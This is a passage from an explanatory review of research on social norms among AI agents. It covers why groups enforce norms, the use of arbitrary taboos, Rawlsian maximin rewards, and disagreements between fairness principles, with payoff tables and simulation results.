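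Many norms can't be enforced this way, because whether an action violates them depends on what the action means. A filter can block a punch, but it can't reliably detect whether a permitted message will mislead its readers. Someone has to read an advertisement to judge whether it is deceptive. If the agents themselves report or punish violations, they must know the norm, and enough of them must apply it in the same way for punishment to deter anyone.

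An agent facing punishment can manage without knowing the norm, as Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners did, but it then has to break the norm to discover the penalty. This is acceptable when the result is a fine in a repeated game, but much less so when the harm is irreversible. An agent that already knows the norm can avoid the first violation if it expects a sanction or minds breaking the norm. When two thirds of violations go unreported, as in the simulated town, compliance depends a good deal on whether the agent minds breaking the norm.

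None of these experiments shows how much stating a norm helps when a group already enforces it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues come closest, but they would need a fourth group of firms, with the same sanctions and no stated rule, to show whether firms can learn the norm from the penalties.

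## What happens when the shared norm is useless, unfair or disputed?

Punishment can make agents follow a norm even when it does no good. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, groups sometimes settled on a berry that no agent preferred, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents sometimes came to believe that moving while facing east was forbidden. A norm can also leave some agents much worse off than others, and two agents can follow different norms that are each reasonable. In all these cases, agents may know their norms well and still cooperate badly.

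### What a pointless rule can reveal

Human groups have many arbitrary norms. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows longer and uses bright feathers. (The 48 norms that Wynn and colleagues used to test language models were arbitrary too.)

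Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that useless norms provide low-risk evidence of whether a group enforces its rules. Someone who depends on others to punish theft would like to know whether they do, but being robbed is a harmful way to find out. If the same people also object to bright feathers, seeing them object when someone wears some provides similar evidence at almost no risk.

In their model, two members of a group meet in each round, and an outsider has a chance to break one of the group's rules. One member, chosen at random, is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. The model assumes that

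- some members always punish violations they witness as bystanders, and the rest never do,
- the outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks the rule,
- under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not, while under an arbitrary rule the victim gets 0 either way,
- punishers pay a small cost in every round to signal that they will punish, and
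- members know all the rules but not how many members are punishers, and can leave for good at any time and get 0 from then on.

If we ignore the signalling cost, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. Each member estimates the share of punishers as a/(a + b), where a is the number of punishers it has met and b is the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that reflects the member's initial belief. Suppose a member starts with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, an estimate of 60%. If the first bystander it meets is a non-punisher, the estimate drops to 40%. The member now has a reason to leave, even if 60% of the group are punishers. Arbitrary rules add rounds without reducing the number of important ones. If nine rounds in ten are arbitrary, the member observes ten bystanders, on average, for each time it risks a loss.

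Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if signalling is free, uncertainty about enforcement does members almost no harm when nearly all rounds are arbitrary. Let d be the share of arbitrary rounds, and let a member watch for 1/√(1 − d) rounds before deciding whether to stay. When d rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the member watches 100 rounds instead of 10, but the average number of important rounds among them falls from 0.1 to 0.01. When d is close enough to 1, a member can therefore learn as much as it likes with very little risk.

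They then simulated groups of 100 members in which 60% were punishers, but members had suddenly become unsure of this. Signalling reduced members' rewards only slightly. When 90% of rounds were arbitrary, about three quarters of the groups still existed after some 250 important rounds per member, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members before stabilising. In another simulation, the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, so members were better off leaving, and groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner.

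The benefit disappears if signalling lowers payoffs too much. A punisher is the potential victim in half of its rounds, so with 60% punishers, it gains an average of (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 from each important round. If nine rounds in ten are arbitrary, it loses payoff to signalling in ten rounds for each important one. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if the loss per round is below roughly 0.01. In simulations where members were already confident about enforcement, a loss of 0.02 per round made groups with many arbitrary rules collapse quickly, while groups with the fewest kept their members.

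The argument assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If those who mock bright feathers do nothing about theft, their mockery is misleading. Where the assumption holds, an artificial agent that ignores arbitrary norms could deprive people of evidence they rely on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future research. They also point out that an agent should know which norms are arbitrary, so that it gives those up first when it can't comply with every norm.

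### Practice at punishing

Arbitrary norms may also help agents learn how to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents that learned only from reward, with eight playing in each episode. Berries gave a reward of 4, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the reward it got from eating berries dropped to 1.

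The agents could also zap each other, which normally reduced the zapper's reward by 20 and the target's by 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The software marked any agent that ate it with a colour that only the others could see, and an agent that zapped a marked agent gained 15 instead of losing 20. In other populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, and compared them with populations without taboos.

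Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because too much happened between eating it and suffering the effect. With one or two taboos, punishment came sooner than the poison's effect, and the agents learned to avoid the berry. Their groups then earned more than groups without taboos, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

Groups with the pointless second taboo did best for part of the training. They earned significantly more than groups with one taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal periods (roughly 300 to 600 million steps), but the difference in the sixth was not significant after correction for ten comparisons. They earned more even though every punishment of a marked agent reduced the group's total reward by 20, the value of five berries.

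Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice agents get at chasing and zapping marked agents, because two taboo berries lead to more violations early on. This skill is the same for every taboo. More reliable punishment then teaches agents to avoid both berries, including the poisonous one. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although their world contained twice as many.

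Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by putting each one in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to zap the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

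The advantage is temporary and doesn't seem to require a pointless rule. A second taboo on another poisonous berry would presumably have given agents the same practice at punishing and protected them too. Agents that already know how to punish, such as language models that can file a report, probably have less to gain from practice. The experiment also doesn't test explicit norms in the agents, because the software determined what counted as a violation and rewarded the punishers.

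### Norms that put the worst-off first

Agents that learn norms from existing behaviour can also learn unfair or outdated ones. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses agents trained on children's stories, which may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion within ten years. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object more generally that common behaviour may not be right. Their RAWL·E agents therefore also use maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to whoever is worst off.

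In two games, four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to each other. An agent's well-being is the time it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. In one game, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more than others.

A RAWL·E agent gains 0.4 when it raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. To offset this extra reward, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the agent's reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8. Throwing a berry to another agent earns 0.5. Suppose a well-fed agent can either eat a berry or throw it to the worst-off agent. A baseline agent, which learns without the maximin reward, gets 1 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4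 for eating and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing.

Each agent records its own behaviour as if-then rules, such as "if my health is high, I have a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low, throw a berry". A rule's score is the number of times the agent has used it multiplied by the reward it brought, with a discount for age. When an agent's list gets too long, the lowest-scoring rules are removed. A rule becomes a norm once 90% of the agents share it. But the policy doesn't use these rules to choose actions, so they describe what the agents do and are not an explicit norm representation.

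These are the averages over 2,000 test episodes:

| | Allotments, baseline | Allotments, RAWL·E | Tall and short, baseline | Tall and short, RAWL·E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality in well-being (0 means equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Berries eaten by the group | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
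| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |
| Uses of norms about throwing berries | 26.32 | 41.94 | 14.61 | 26.58 |

RAWL·E groups were fairer, and the group as a whole was no worse off. In the allotments, total well-being rose by 16%. The differences in berries eaten were not significant, so some of the extra well-being may have come from berries that agents were carrying but had not eaten.

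RAWL·E groups also had more general norms about throwing berries. One was "if health is high, throw a berry", whereas baseline groups' norms had more conditions. Woodgate and colleagues see this as an advantage because general norms cover more situations. However, an agent that strictly followed the quoted norm would throw berries even when nobody needed them.

The baseline groups also had norms, so the comparison is about which norms emerge, not whether having norms helps. The maximin reward probably explains the difference, since it directly rewards agents for helping the worst-off. It also requires every agent to know how well all the others are doing. Because it is added to the ordinary reward, a large enough gain in that reward could outweigh it.

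### Two reasonable ways to share

Maximin is only one idea of fairness, and developers who train their agents separately may choose different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study what happens when such agents meet. One of their games has the payoffs in the following example. A farm's agent and a shop's agent must choose between daily and weekly deliveries, and nothing gets delivered unless they choose the same:

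| | Shop's agent chooses daily | Shop's agent chooses weekly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm's agent chooses daily | Farm 4, shop 1 | 0 each |
| Farm's agent chooses weekly | 0 each | 2 each |

Daily deliveries give the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Weekly deliveries are better for the worse-off agent, who gets 2 instead of 1. Choosing between them by a coin toss that both agents can see would give average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest possible product, another standard measure of a fair bargain. All three principles are impartial, because none depends on which agent is which.

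If the farm's agent insists on the highest total and the shop's agent insists on helping the worst-off, both get 0 every round. Over 20 rounds, the farm gets at least 40 less and the shop at least 20 less than they would from either kind of delivery. The failure doesn't require selfishness, because both also get 0 if the agents swap principles and each insists on the arrangement that suits the other.

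Some conflicts of interest are easier to settle. If one arrangement gave the two agents 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, tossing a fair coin would be the right way to choose under any impartial principle. If the first gave them 15 and 10 and the second 1 and 11, there would be no impartial case for the second.

Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents, which take their partner's learning into account, in separate pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. These agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In the game with the delivery payoffs, some pairs had learned one arrangement and some the other, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. Nobody had given the LOLA agents a principle of fairness, so agents can have this problem without explicit norms.

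Other agents used a version of tit-for-tat built around a principle the designer chose. Such an agent learns one policy that follows the principle and another that punishes, and it switches to the second when its partner departs from the first. Stastny and colleagues tested these agents in a game with two kinds of coin. The agents had to collect one kind together, and it benefited one of them more. Each coin of the other kind belonged to one agent alone. Under a principle of maximizing only the total reward, both agents should always collect the shared coins. When a partner whose principle also valued equality took some of its own coins to even out the rewards, an agent following the first principle sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it.

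### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent has a list of acceptable principles and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only if the partner is really defecting. The agent needs some explicit representation of the alternatives to distinguish a partner that follows another principle of fairness from one that is defecting.

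In the coin game, the agents' principles were the highest total and the highest total minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 1 means that the outcome was the best possible according to at least one of the two, and 0 means that cooperation failed:

| Principles the first agent accepts | Second accepts only the total | Second accepts only the total with the penalty | Second accepts both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
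| Only the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the total with the penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent cared only about the total and the second also about equality, they scored 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. When the principles were swapped, the agents scored 0.92 without flexibility, presumably because the agent that gained more from the shared coins would let its partner catch up, and the partner didn't require it.

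Flexibility would also help with the deliveries. If both agents chose at random until they matched, they would waste one round on average. A flexible agent would also waste one round on average with a partner that never changed its choice.

### The advantage of insisting

Flexible agents are easy to exploit, however. Suppose each developer decides in advance whether its agent will insist on the arrangement it prefers or accept either. If we ignore the rounds wasted before they agree, the average payoffs are:

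| | Shop's agent insists on weekly | Shop's agent accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm's agent insists on daily | 0 each | Farm 4, shop 1 |
| Farm's agent accepts either | 2 each | Farm 3, shop 1.5 |

Each side does better to insist if the other's agent is flexible. By insisting, the farm gets 4 instead of 3, and the shop gets 2 instead of 1.5. But if both insist, they get nothing. The developers are now playing a game of Chicken, in which each wants to be the one that doesn't swerve. In one equilibrium, each developer makes its agent insist with probability one third, so both agents insist in one pairing out of nine.

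Stastny and colleagues show that this is a general trade-off. Suppose daily and weekly deliveries are both equilibria, so neither agent can gain by departing from one while its partner sticks to it. The farm can't get more than 2 when the shop follows the weekly norm, or it would gain by departing from that norm. Likewise, the shop can't get more than 1 when the farm follows the daily norm. So if the farm follows the daily norm and the shop follows the weekly one, they get at most 2 and 1 respectively, which is worse than either arrangement. Agents can do better only if they are willing to give way, and a partner can exploit that willingness.

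The agents could adopt another norm for settling these disagreements, such as tossing a coin. But an agent that puts the worst-off first would object, because the shop gets 1.5 on average from the coin toss, compared with 2 from weekly deliveries. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use.

Their experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but real firms may have reasons to misreport theirs. If the shop claimed that daily deliveries cost it 1 instead of earning it 1, the total reward from daily deliveries would appear to be 3. Even an agent that maximized only the total would then choose weekly deliveries.
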